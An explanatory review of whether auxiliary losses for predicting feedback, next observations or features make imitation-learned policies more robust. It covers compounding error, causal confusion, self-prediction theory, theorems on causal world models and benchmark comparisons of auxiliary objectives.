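# Auxiliary prediction losses in imitation learning: does predicting feedback or consequences make policies more robust?

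## Imitation learning, auxiliary prediction losses and kinds of robustness

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by showing it recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm, a planning program in a simulated world, or a strong language model using a computer terminal. Training produces a policy, which is a function, here a neural network, that takes what the agent observes and returns what it should do next. The method needs no reward signal and no trial and error, which explains much of its appeal for robots and language agents.

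A weakness of imitation learning is that recordings show what the expert did but seldom what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Some researchers therefore add a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss. The network must still copy the expert's action, but it must also predict what follows, such as a reward, a one-sentence comment or the next camera image. They hope that a policy trained this way copes better when conditions differ from the recordings. Whether it does depends largely on what "robustness" means, since researchers use the word for several different things.

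### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary labelled dataset in which the observation o_t is the input and the expert's action a_t is the label. Training minimises

L_action(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_t),

where θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ(a_t | o_t) for the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Chen, Tover and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, use this log-likelihood for policies that act from images. Supervised fine-tuning of a language agent on expert transcripts is the same thing, with the sum running over the tokens the agent wrote. Robot policies that output continuous motions often use a squared error or a related regression loss instead.

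Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. A policy breaks that assumption because its own actions affect what it observes next. Suppose a robot arm closes its gripper slightly to one side of a mug's handle. No demonstration contains the resulting scene, so the policy's next action is close to a guess and may lead to a scene even less like the demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, and concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy's actions affect its later observations.

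Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let the policy π disagree with the expert π* with probability ε per step, measured on the states the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The rough argument is that a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each. After that mistake, nothing guarantees that the policy will return to familiar states, so it may incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10, whereas it would be 0.1 in expectation if mistakes did not affect later steps. The bound is tight because the cost does grow with T² in some problems.

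Ross and colleagues also propose a remedy, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, adds those labels to the dataset and retrains. The performance gap between the policy and the expert then grows only linearly in T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. But DAgger needs an expert who is available to label new states during training, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

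The problem is worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that on some problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. This holds even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, and a suitable loss can sometimes remove it. In the continuous case, it helps to use a different sort of policy, such as one that commits to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking), or to collect demonstrations that cover more of the state space. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on those two interventions.

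The theorem covers any algorithm that learns only from expert trajectories, which already include the states that followed each action. Adding a loss for predicting the next state on the same demonstrations therefore cannot prevent the worst-case failure of a smooth deterministic policy. However, the proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions. Prediction losses that use other data, such as records of what happens after non-expert actions, could in principle avoid this limit.

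### One network with two heads

The usual design has a shared trunk and two small output modules, or heads. The trunk turns the observation, or the history so far, into a representation z_t, a set of internal activations. The action head computes the action from z_t. The prediction head usually takes z_t together with the action a_t and outputs a forecast of what comes next. Chen and colleagues explain why the action should enter only at the head: the policy needs z_t in order to choose a_t, so z_t cannot depend on it. The joint loss is

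L = L_action + λ L_aux,

where λ sets how much the forecast counts. At λ = 0 this is plain behaviour cloning. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, use a loss of this form for robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, while McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025), in *FOSSIL*, let training adjust the weights on the separate terms. In the plainest version the engineer deletes the prediction head after training, and the policy runs exactly as it would have without it. Any benefit must then sit in the trunk.

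The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of from an expert. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gave a game-playing agent several side tasks, including predicting the next reward from three recent frames. The reward predictor was used only to shape the shared features. On 3D maze and laser-tag levels, the agent averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same agent without the side tasks.

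A single training step shows how the auxiliary loss enters training. In a grid world, a simulated floor plan of square cells, an agent is given the instruction "pick up the red ball". The observation shows a closed door straight ahead, the expert's action is "open", and the next observation shows the door open. Suppose the trunk computes z_t and the action head gives "open" a probability of 0.6, so L_action = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The prediction head receives z_t and the action "open". To keep the arithmetic simple, it predicts only whether the cell ahead will be passable. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, then L_aux = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and with λ = 0.1 the joint loss is 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.67.

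In the update, each head's weights change only in response to its own loss, while the trunk's weights move in the direction −(∇L_action + 0.1 ∇L_aux), which combines both gradients. If the trunk has encoded a closed door much like a wall, the auxiliary loss pushes it to encode them differently, perhaps well before the action loss would have.

An auxiliary prediction loss does not necessarily change the trunk in a way that helps the policy act. Training may reduce most of the prediction error by changing the prediction head's weights rather than the trunk's, or the trunk may use capacity on details that no action depends on. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a good forecast does not by itself show that the policy has a better representation for acting.

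### What the second head can predict, and what data it needs

The door example offers four possible targets, and they differ greatly in price.

A scalar reward is the smallest prediction target. The head outputs one number, or a class such as positive, zero or negative. A video game generates rewards automatically, but most demonstration sets record none, or only a final success or failure, so someone has to supply values for the intermediate steps.

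Language feedback carries more information, since a comment can include the reason an action was wrong. McCallum and colleagues turn each comment into a vector with a frozen sentence encoder and train a head to predict the next time step's vector, using squared error. Their comments come from rules with privileged access to the simulator's state, which are triggered when, for example, the agent picks up the wrong object or tries to walk through a closed door. They concede that step-by-step feedback outside a simulator will probably need human annotators or an elaborate reward model, and sentences may cost more to collect than scores. Feedback prediction also needs suboptimal trajectories, which contain mistakes and their correction, because an expert who never errs receives only praise, from which the head can't learn what a mistake leads to.

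The next observation needs no annotation, because the recording already contains it. For language agents, *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts in which commands alternate with the terminal's replies. The replies make up about 45% of the tokens, but standard fine-tuning uses them only as context and leaves them out of the loss. Including them requires a change to the loss mask but no additional text, parameters or forward passes.

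Such transcripts still cover only what followed the expert's commands. To widen the coverage, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, have the agent propose alternative actions at each state the expert visited, carry them out and record the resulting text, such as an error message after an invalid date on a booking site. This requires no reward or further expert labels, but it does require an environment where the agent can safely try wrong actions. The resulting dataset can be up to ten times the size of the expert one.

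For robots the next observation is an image, and predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation. *AWM-VLA* (2026) adds that predicting pixels conflicts with choosing actions, since reconstructing an image depends on texture and fine spatial detail, while choosing an action needs a more compact representation. Jaderberg and colleagues had already seen a version of this on their maze levels, where a loss for reconstructing the input sped up early learning but lowered the final scores. Many robot policies therefore predict features of a later frame instead, training the head to match an image encoder's output for that frame. Ma and colleagues use a frozen encoder and the loss 1 − cos(ẑ, z), which is zero when the predicted vector ẑ points in the same direction as the true one, z. This again requires only the recorded video, plus a pretrained encoder, whose features may not contain what the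 task needs.

### Joint training, pretraining and planning

In joint training, the imitation and prediction losses both train the trunk from start to finish. In pretraining, the network first learns to predict, then learns to imitate with the prediction loss switched off. Chen and colleagues test both arrangements. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* uses the two-stage order, so its method has an auxiliary task but no λ. The order can matter because later imitation training can overwrite what the network learned in the first stage. *Don't Mask the Environment* therefore includes a control that gives the model the same amount of observation training, but earlier.

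Planning with a world model differs from auxiliary prediction because the planner uses predictions to choose actions, without an imitation policy. A world model is a network F that takes the current state and a series of candidate actions and predicts the resulting state. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the basic loop. The planner encodes the current image as z_1 and an image of the goal as z_g, then searches for the actions a_1, …, a_h that minimize the distance ‖F(a_1, …, a_h; z_1) − z_g‖. The robot carries out the first few actions and takes a new image, and the planner searches again. Because the plan depends on these predictions, errors in them directly harm the choice of actions. Over long horizons, the errors build up and the number of candidate plans grows rapidly. A policy with a discarded prediction head avoids both problems, but it cannot compare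 the predicted outcomes of two actions before taking one. Some robot policies combine these approaches by keeping a predictive module running to inform the action head.

### Four things called robustness

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that their side tasks improved robustness, meaning that the agent's score depended less on settings such as the learning rate. Imitation learning researchers rarely use "robustness" in this sense and usually mean one of four other properties.

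*Robustness to altered inputs.* The task stays the same but the policy's inputs change, through a shifted camera, different lighting, a noisy sensor or a reworded instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such changes built on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A policy can score well on this kind of test because it ignores the input being changed. Several policies seemed fairly robust to rewording, but one of them did about as well on a whole group of tasks with a blank instruction. When the instruction named a different target object, success fell almost to zero.

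*Robustness to altered executed actions* is the ability to cope when the body performs a different action from the one the policy chose, because of a worn motor, a push or a control fault. McCallum and colleagues simulate this by replacing the chosen action at random steps. This is the most direct test of compounding error, because the disturbance puts the agent in states that the demonstrations may not contain. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 disturbances to several robot policies and found that noise on the actions was the most damaging. The success rate of π0, a widely used policy and the most robust of those tested, dropped to 52.4% when the noise was 2.5% of the maximum allowed, and the policy failed completely at 5%.

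*Robustness to missing or misleading feedback.* This applies only to policies that read feedback as an input while acting, not to those that only predicted it during training. Researchers can test it by withholding the comments or replacing them with random English sentences, as McCallum and colleagues do.

*Robustness to new tasks or layouts* means coping with a combination of colour and shape the agent has not seen before, a larger room, or a target in an unfamiliar place. The correct behaviour changes in these cases, so the agent should not keep its actions the same.

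Robustness of one kind is weak evidence of robustness of another. Guo and colleagues tested an add-on that finds and paints over distracting parts of the image. It raised success by 4.0 percentage points on average under visual corruptions but did not raise it under the other kinds of change. A single benchmark category can also mix two kinds of robustness. The "layout" changes in LIBERO-Plus include adding stray objects and moving the target, and several policies that performed almost as well with stray objects did much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues infer that these policies had memorised where objects were placed.

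### Retention

A policy can do better under perturbation because the perturbation lowers its success rate less, or because it was a better policy to begin with. Retention, which is success under perturbation divided by success without it, separates these two explanations. McCallum and colleagues mean this ratio when they write that a model retains 75% of its original performance.

Consider some invented numbers for 100 tasks.

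| Policy | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| With auxiliary loss, case A | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| With auxiliary loss, case B | 80% | 56% | 70% |

In case A the auxiliary loss adds 15 points of success under disturbance, which a paper could truthfully report as a large gain on a robustness benchmark. Yet disturbance still removes a quarter of the policy's undisturbed success. In case B success under disturbance rises by 11 points, but retention falls. The training need not have damaged anything. Under disturbance, the policy may still pass all 45 tasks it passed before, plus 11 of the 20 it has newly learned. Retention would then fall because the policy handles the new tasks less reliably than the old ones.

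The same pattern appears in real measurements. Under the layout changes of LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 97.1% to 77.1%, and π0-fast's falls from 85.5% to 70.3%. OpenVLA-OFT is the more successful policy with or without the changes, but its retention is lower, at 79% against 82%. Retention is also misleading on its own, since a policy that falls from 10% to 9% retains 90% of its success rate but is still too unreliable to be useful.

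## Why predicting consequences might help a policy, and when it should not

An auxiliary prediction loss might help because an action label carries little information about the state. Many different situations call for the same action, so a network can copy the expert perfectly even if its trunk leaves out most of what the expert was looking at. What happens after the action usually depends on more of the state, so a network trained to predict it has to keep more in its trunk, possibly including whatever still matters when conditions change.

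*Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) gives an extreme case of the first half of this argument. The expert knows the task, but the recordings do not include it. The useful content of an observation o is a unit vector φ(o), and the expert's action is that vector rotated by c, a random rotation that represents the hidden task. Averaged over tasks, every action is equally likely whatever the observation. The best possible cloned policy therefore ignores the observation, and a trunk that maps every observation to zero reaches the minimum of the cloning loss, even with unlimited data. No action head later trained on that trunk can do any of the tasks. A loss that also involves the next observation can avoid this, because the next observation depends on both φ(o) and the action taken.

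### A position and a cue

A smaller example shows how prediction can help and how the policy can still fail to benefit. An agent is at position p on a line, with p drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. An action a moves it to p − 0.5a, and the expert takes action sign(p), which is +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. The observation also contains a cue k, such as the colour of a two-colour lamp, and k = sign(p) in every demonstration.

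A policy can reach zero cloning loss from k alone by copying the lamp. It can also reach zero loss from p, so training on the action labels does not favor using the position.

We now add a loss for predicting the next position, p − 0.5 sign(p). If k = 1, p is uniform on [0, 1], so the next position is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. It has the same distribution if k = −1, so the lamp does not help predict it. The best forecast from k alone is always 0, with a mean squared error equal to the variance of that distribution, 1/12 (about 0.083), while a forecast from p has zero error.

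Suppose first that the trunk can pass on only one number, either p or k. The joint loss is lower with p for any λ above zero. If someone rewires the lamp so that k = −sign(p), the policy that uses p acts as before, but the policy that copied the lamp moves away from the centre, from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.3.

With room for two numbers, the trunk can pass on both.

| Trunk passes on | Action head reads | Action loss | Prediction error | Correct with the cue flipped? |
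|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | k | 0 | 1/12 | No |
| p | p | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| p and k | p | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| p and k | k | 0 | 0 | No |

The policies in the last two rows have identical losses, so no choice of λ favors one over the other. A probe, a simple model fitted to the frozen activations to see what they contain, would recover p perfectly from both. Yet one of these policies fails on every step once the lamp changes, so a better representation does not guarantee a better policy.

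If anything, the lamp k is easier to use than p. Because k is always a full unit from zero, while p can be arbitrarily close to it, a linear action head with small weights can match the labels more confidently from k.

Even the one-number case assumes that the trunk passes on only one of its inputs. If the trunk can combine them, it may pass on z = p + 2k. In the demonstrations z has the right sign, and the prediction head, which also receives the action, can recover p by subtracting 2a, so both losses are again zero. With the lamp flipped, p = 0.3 gives z = −1.7 and the wrong action. A tight bottleneck therefore makes the robust solution more likely but does not guarantee it.

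### A cue that is itself a consequence

Unlike the lamp, many real cues are related to the agent's behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, which compares two cloned driving policies. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations, but on the road the first policy brakes only when the light is already on. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the expert's action very well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

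*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) states the error in terms of probabilities. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake). Here "do" means that the value is set from outside. Behaviour cloning estimates P(brake | light on), but De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy robust to shifts in the state needs P(brake | do(light on)).

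*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) tested the effect of adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a symbol on the screen. The policies with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations or failed outright. In Pong, it lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the reward. The paper also cites earlier driving results from the game GTA-V, which compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out actions better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better), but on the road it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Researchers are still developing remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses records of where the expert was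 looking to shape the representation.

De Haan and colleagues did not test prediction losses, but the effect of one in their example is fairly clear. The next camera frame includes the dashboard, so the brake light is part of the prediction target. Whether it will be on depends on the action, which the prediction head receives as input. The current light also shows whether the car has been slowing down, which helps predict the road ahead. The prediction loss therefore encourages the trunk to keep information about the light as well as the pedestrian, which returns the policy to the situation in the last two rows of the table. The prediction head may even have learned that braking turns on the light, the fact that makes the light useless for deciding when to brake, but no term in the joint loss connects that fact to the action head.

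Feedback prediction looks better here because its target is a comment, such as "you braked too late for the pedestrian", that doesn't include the light. But training on such comments requires recordings in which someone braked too late.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose also needs information that the original demonstrations do not contain. They train one network to act from any subset of the input variables, where each subset is a guess about what causes the expert's actions. They then find the right subset by asking the expert what to do in selected states, or by running policies that use different subsets and comparing their rewards.

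### Forecasts learned from experts alone

Expert recordings also limit what the prediction head can learn. In the position example, two rules fit every recorded transition. The next position could be p − 0.5a, or it could be p − 0.5 sign(p) whatever the agent does. If the agent at 0.3 takes the wrong action, −1, the first rule predicts 0.8 and the second −0.2, and no demonstration shows which is correct. A prediction head can therefore have zero error on this dataset without having learned that actions have any effect. It has then learned only what usually happens when an expert acts, which is of little use for recovering from a mistake.

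Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studies the same difficulty with several agents acting at once, where a model can mistake the agents' habits for the physics of the environment. The proposed remedy is to replace the expert's action with an independent random one some of the time, so that the recorded actions follow

P^σ(a | s) = (1 − σ) π_exp(a | s) + σ ζ(a),

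where π_exp is the expert, ζ is random noise and σ is the share of random actions. At σ = 0 the data cannot separate the agents' intentions from the physics. Ghosh proves a bound on the model's error under new policies that shrinks in proportion to 1/√σ. In simulated coordination tasks, error under adversarial policies fell by up to two orders of magnitude. Ghosh also pooled 1,240 trained models to ask whether those that had recovered a better causal graph predicted more accurately. They did, but only because a larger σ improved both; at a fixed σ the association disappeared. The variety of the recorded actions mattered more than the structure built into the model.

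Random actions improve the forecast, but whether they also improve the policy depends on the cue. In the position example, the prediction head would learn that actions matter, but the lamp would still match sign(p) and the action head could continue to use it. Random actions are more likely to help with the brake light, because random braking would sometimes switch it on where the expert sees no reason to brake. If the training labels remain the expert's own choices, the light would then be a less reliable guide to them. However, the GTA-V policies were trained on data with broadly similar perturbations, and they still drove worse when given access to the car's history.

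### Irrelevant detail and limited capacity

One drawback of predicting every pixel is that the model must also account for changes that no action caused. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) makes this point about a related problem, inferring actions from videos that don't record them.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found signs of the same drawback in imitation learning. They pretrained image encoders on simulated demonstrations, mostly of robot manipulation, using several objectives, then trained another network to recover the simulator's true state from the encoders' features. One objective, forward prediction, was to predict the next observation. Another, inverse dynamics, was to predict the action that links two successive observations. Features from the two objectives gave about the same training error, but the forward-prediction features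 did much worse on held-out data. They conclude that forward prediction kept the relevant information but also a lot of extraneous detail, which made overfitting easier. When they trained small policies on the frozen features, inverse dynamics was the only objective that consistently beat training from scratch.

Their explanation is that forward prediction requires learning both an encoder from images to states and a decoder from states back to images, and that the decoder may be much harder to learn. Inverse dynamics requires only the encoder. However, these experiments pretrained the encoder without an imitation loss. In joint training, the action loss can discourage the encoder from representing irrelevant detail.

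How hard it pushes depends on λ and on the scale of the targets, as a further number in the position example shows. Let b be the brightness of the room, uniform on [−3, 3] and constant within an episode, and let the prediction target be the next position together with the next brightness. The trunk can again pass on only one of its inputs. If it passes on p, the action loss is zero, but the brightness is unpredictable and adds its full variance of 6²/12 = 3. If it passes on b, the brightness costs nothing and the position costs 1/12, but the policy must guess the action, which costs ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The joint losses are

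- with p: 3λ
- with b: 0.69 + λ/12

Above λ ≈ 0.24, encoding the brightness gives the lower joint loss. The trunk then discards everything the action depends on, which makes the policy worse even without any shift. A smaller λ or a trunk twice as wide eliminates the problem.

Behaviour cloning has an action label for every step, and there is some evidence that far fewer labels can keep irrelevant noise out of a learned code. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses a linear model that infers actions from pairs of observations containing noise unrelated to the actions. The noise spoils the learned code, but adding a loss for predicting the true action on only 1% of the training data prevents this.

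Results from reinforcement learning also suggest that the balance varies from task to task. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that prediction losses help most in networks with limited resources, which fits the one-number version of the example, where a narrow trunk had to drop the lamp. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), a loss for predicting future features was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and its effect varied more than that of any other component. Some designs limit the interference. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) places a small adapter network between the shared representation and the feature forecast, so that the forecasting loss does not constrain the representation directly. Other designs restrict the prediction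 gradient to certain layers. Researchers can also measure how often the two gradients conflict.

### What self-prediction preserves

Predicting features instead of pixels seems to solve the problem of irrelevant detail, but it creates a new problem if the network also learns the features. In this setup, called self-prediction, the trunk encodes the current observation and a predictor tries to match the trunk's encoding of the next observation. A trunk that gives every observation the same encoding makes the prediction perfect, but the encoding contains no information. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) starts from this flaw and examines why the collapse often doesn't happen in practice.

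In their linear model, a matrix Φ turns each state x into k features and a smaller matrix P predicts the features of the next state y. The loss is

L(Φ, P) = E‖PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy‖².

Two details of training prevent collapse. The gradient does not flow through the target Φᵀy, so training cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The predictor P also learns much faster than Φ, so it is always close to the best predictor for the current features. Tang and colleagues prove that under these conditions ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training, so the features can rotate together but can't merge. On small random problems, removing either condition made two initially perpendicular features begin to line up.

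If the matrix of transition probabilities between states is symmetric, and some assumptions about initialisation and sampling hold, training moves the learned features towards the matrix's eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, although it can get stuck on the way. Roughly, these are the patterns over states that the dynamics carry forward most strongly from one step to the next. *On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) had already connected a range of auxiliary tasks to the spectrum of the transition matrix.

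In imitation learning, the transition matrix comes from the expert's policy, so self-prediction favours features that describe how states change under the expert's behaviour. *R2R2* (2026) notes that every such matrix has an eigenvalue of 1. A feature that is the same in all states always has that eigenvalue, so self-prediction can use part of its capacity on a feature that gives the policy no information.

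In the position example, self-prediction is weaker than predicting the position itself. After the expert's first move, the agent stays between −0.5 and 0.5 and crosses zero at each step, for example from 0.3 to −0.2 and back to 0.3, so the lamp alternates between +1 and −1. A trunk that encodes only the lamp can therefore predict its own next output exactly, as −k. The loss was meant to make the trunk encode the position, but it is zero even when the trunk does not. Predicting the recorded next position, or features from a separate frozen encoder that include the position, would not allow this shortcut.

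Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, compare self-prediction with predicting the next observation, again in a linear model. Observation prediction keeps the leading singular vectors of the transition matrix, which are the best features if nothing is known about the reward. They therefore expect observation prediction to do better when a prediction loss alone trains the features.

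The ranking reverses when the prediction loss is an auxiliary to the main task, which in this analysis is estimating future reward. If the features that determine reward are few enough to fit into the trunk, the joint loss with self-prediction still has a stationary point where the reward estimates are exact. But if any of those features lie outside the leading singular vectors, adding observation prediction makes the reward estimates at every stationary point worse than the trunk could otherwise achieve. This is the general form of the room-brightness problem, where a distraction can occupy the leading directions and leave too little capacity for what the task needs. The guarantee for self-prediction is modest because training may never reach the good solution.

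Their experiments on five small video games partly agree with the theory. As an auxiliary loss, self-prediction beat observation prediction in three of the five games, and neither loss made the agent perform worse than one trained without it. Used alone, observation prediction was clearly better. The researchers also added a second, irrelevant game to the observations, which should have favored self-prediction. No method was clearly ahead in that test, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

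None of this theory is about behaviour cloning, and most of it assumes that the policy generating the data stays fixed. That assumption holds better for demonstrations than it does in reinforcement learning. The theory covers which information survives in the trunk, but not which part of that information the action head will use after a shift.

### What robust and general agents must contain

Theorems from Google DeepMind appear to support prediction losses much more strongly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to cope with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

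In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on a network of variables that cause one another. A shift is an intervention that changes some of these variables, and the agent is told which shift has occurred. If the agent's expected payoff is within δ of the best possible under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model. To do this, one varies the mixture until the agent's decision changes. Each change marks a point at which two options are equally good, and together these points determine the probabilities in the model. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0, and its error grows linearly with δ when δ is small. The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, so it does not apply to robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models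 Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without that restriction.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of shifts. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that an action a in state s leads to state s′. Then, for n > 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

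|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at n = 2 and about 0.11 at n = 51. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof gives the agent a choice. The agent will try action a in state s many times, say 100, and must commit either to seeing the outcome s′ at most r times or to seeing it more than r times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If the probability of s′ is 0.7, the agent's choice switches when r is near 70, so an observer can infer the probability from its choices. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less idealised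 settings.

These theorems show that very broad competence requires a model, but not that training a network to predict will make it robust. The policy that outputs sign(p) is robust to one shift, the flipped lamp, without containing a model of the dynamics. The step length of 0.5 cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

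Conversely, the agent that reads the lamp can still walk the wrong way even if its trunk encodes a perfect forecast of its next position. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is sufficient for finding good policies under shifts, but only in the sense that someone who has the model and knows the shift can compute a good policy. A planner does that computation, but training an action head to copy labels doesn't require it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their own theorem shows a model exists in the policy but leaves open whether the agent uses it for anything, such as planning.

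A prediction loss may also produce a model that lacks the causal knowledge a policy needs. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know this to adapt when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt point out that no learner can recover a causal model that the training data do not identify. Demonstrations from an expert who always brakes at the right moment, for example, do not identify the causal model.

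## Small policies: comparisons of many auxiliary objectives

Researchers can train small policies from scratch many times, which makes it practical to compare several auxiliary losses on the same demonstrations. Large pretrained robot policies take far more compute to train and start with visual features that a small policy has to learn.

In the broadest early comparison, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that auxiliary losses added little once the cloning baseline used image augmentation. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for instance by shifting, rotating or blurring them, while keeping the expert's action as the label. Later studies have found larger gains in particular settings, but few of them compare against a baseline with augmentation.

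### Five objectives on ten tasks

Chen and colleagues treated each method of learning representations as a set of interchangeable parts: what the network encodes, what target it must relate to that encoding, the form of the loss, the augmentation, and whether the objective runs before cloning or alongside it. From these parts they built five objectives:

- next-observation prediction, with the whole next image as the target
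- inverse dynamics, which recovers the action from two successive images
- image reconstruction, which compresses the current image and rebuilds it
- a contrastive loss, which pulls together the encodings of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images
- a temporal contrastive loss, which does the same for frames eight steps apart

The tasks came from three suites. The DeepMind Control Suite simulates bodies such as a running cheetah, and each task had 250 demonstrations. Procgen consists of video games with generated levels, so a policy can be tested on levels not in the demonstrations. In MAGICAL, an agent moves itself or coloured blocks into marked regions, and the test variants change appearance or dynamics. Each MAGICAL task had only five human demonstrations, but the auxiliary objectives also used 150,000 steps of random behaviour.

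The table gives mean scores over at least five random seeds for joint training. The runs in the last two columns also used augmentation, and the Procgen scores are for new levels.

| Task | Cloning, no augmentation | Cloning, augmented | Plus next-observation prediction | Plus image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 617 | 690 | 723 | 724 |
| finger-spin | 940 | 730 | 755 | 755 |
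| reacher-easy | 452 | 874 | 898 | 903 |
| CoinRun | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Fruitbot | 2.2 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Jumper | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Miner | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MatchRegions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Augmentation usually mattered more than the auxiliary loss. On reacher-easy, augmentation raised the score by 422 points and next-observation prediction added another 24, so augmentation accounts for about 95% of the combined gain. On cheetah-run, it accounts for 69%. On finger-spin, augmentation lowered the score by 210 points, probably because the right action depends on the finger's angle, which rotating the image changes. The auxiliary loss recovered 25 of those points, but the score was still below that of plain cloning without augmentation. Without that baseline, the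 auxiliary loss would have looked like a success.

The gains were also concentrated in the Control Suite, which tests generalisation least. Counting Procgen's training and test levels separately, 13 of the study's 70 comparisons between an auxiliary loss and the augmented baseline showed a significant improvement (p < 0.05, with no correction for the number of comparisons). Eleven of the 13 were in the Control Suite. The other two came from the remaining 55 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. On new levels of Fruitbot and Miner, all five losses lowered the score.

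The last two columns of the table are nearly the same. Predicting the next image did no better than reconstructing the current one, though it should have if the Control Suite gains came from learning the consequences of actions. McCallum and colleagues later got a null result for next-image prediction in a grid world.

Pretraining gave no consistent benefit either, and whether it beat joint training depended on the objective. On new Fruitbot levels, the policy pretrained on next-observation prediction scored −3, compared with 10.9 for joint training and 13.7 for the augmented baseline. On MatchRegions, the temporal contrastive loss worked better as pretraining, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.01 as a joint loss. Inverse dynamics was the best pretraining objective in the experiments of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Here, pretraining with it roughly matched the baseline on most tasks, but using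 it as a joint loss cut the MatchRegions score from 0.43 to 0.23.

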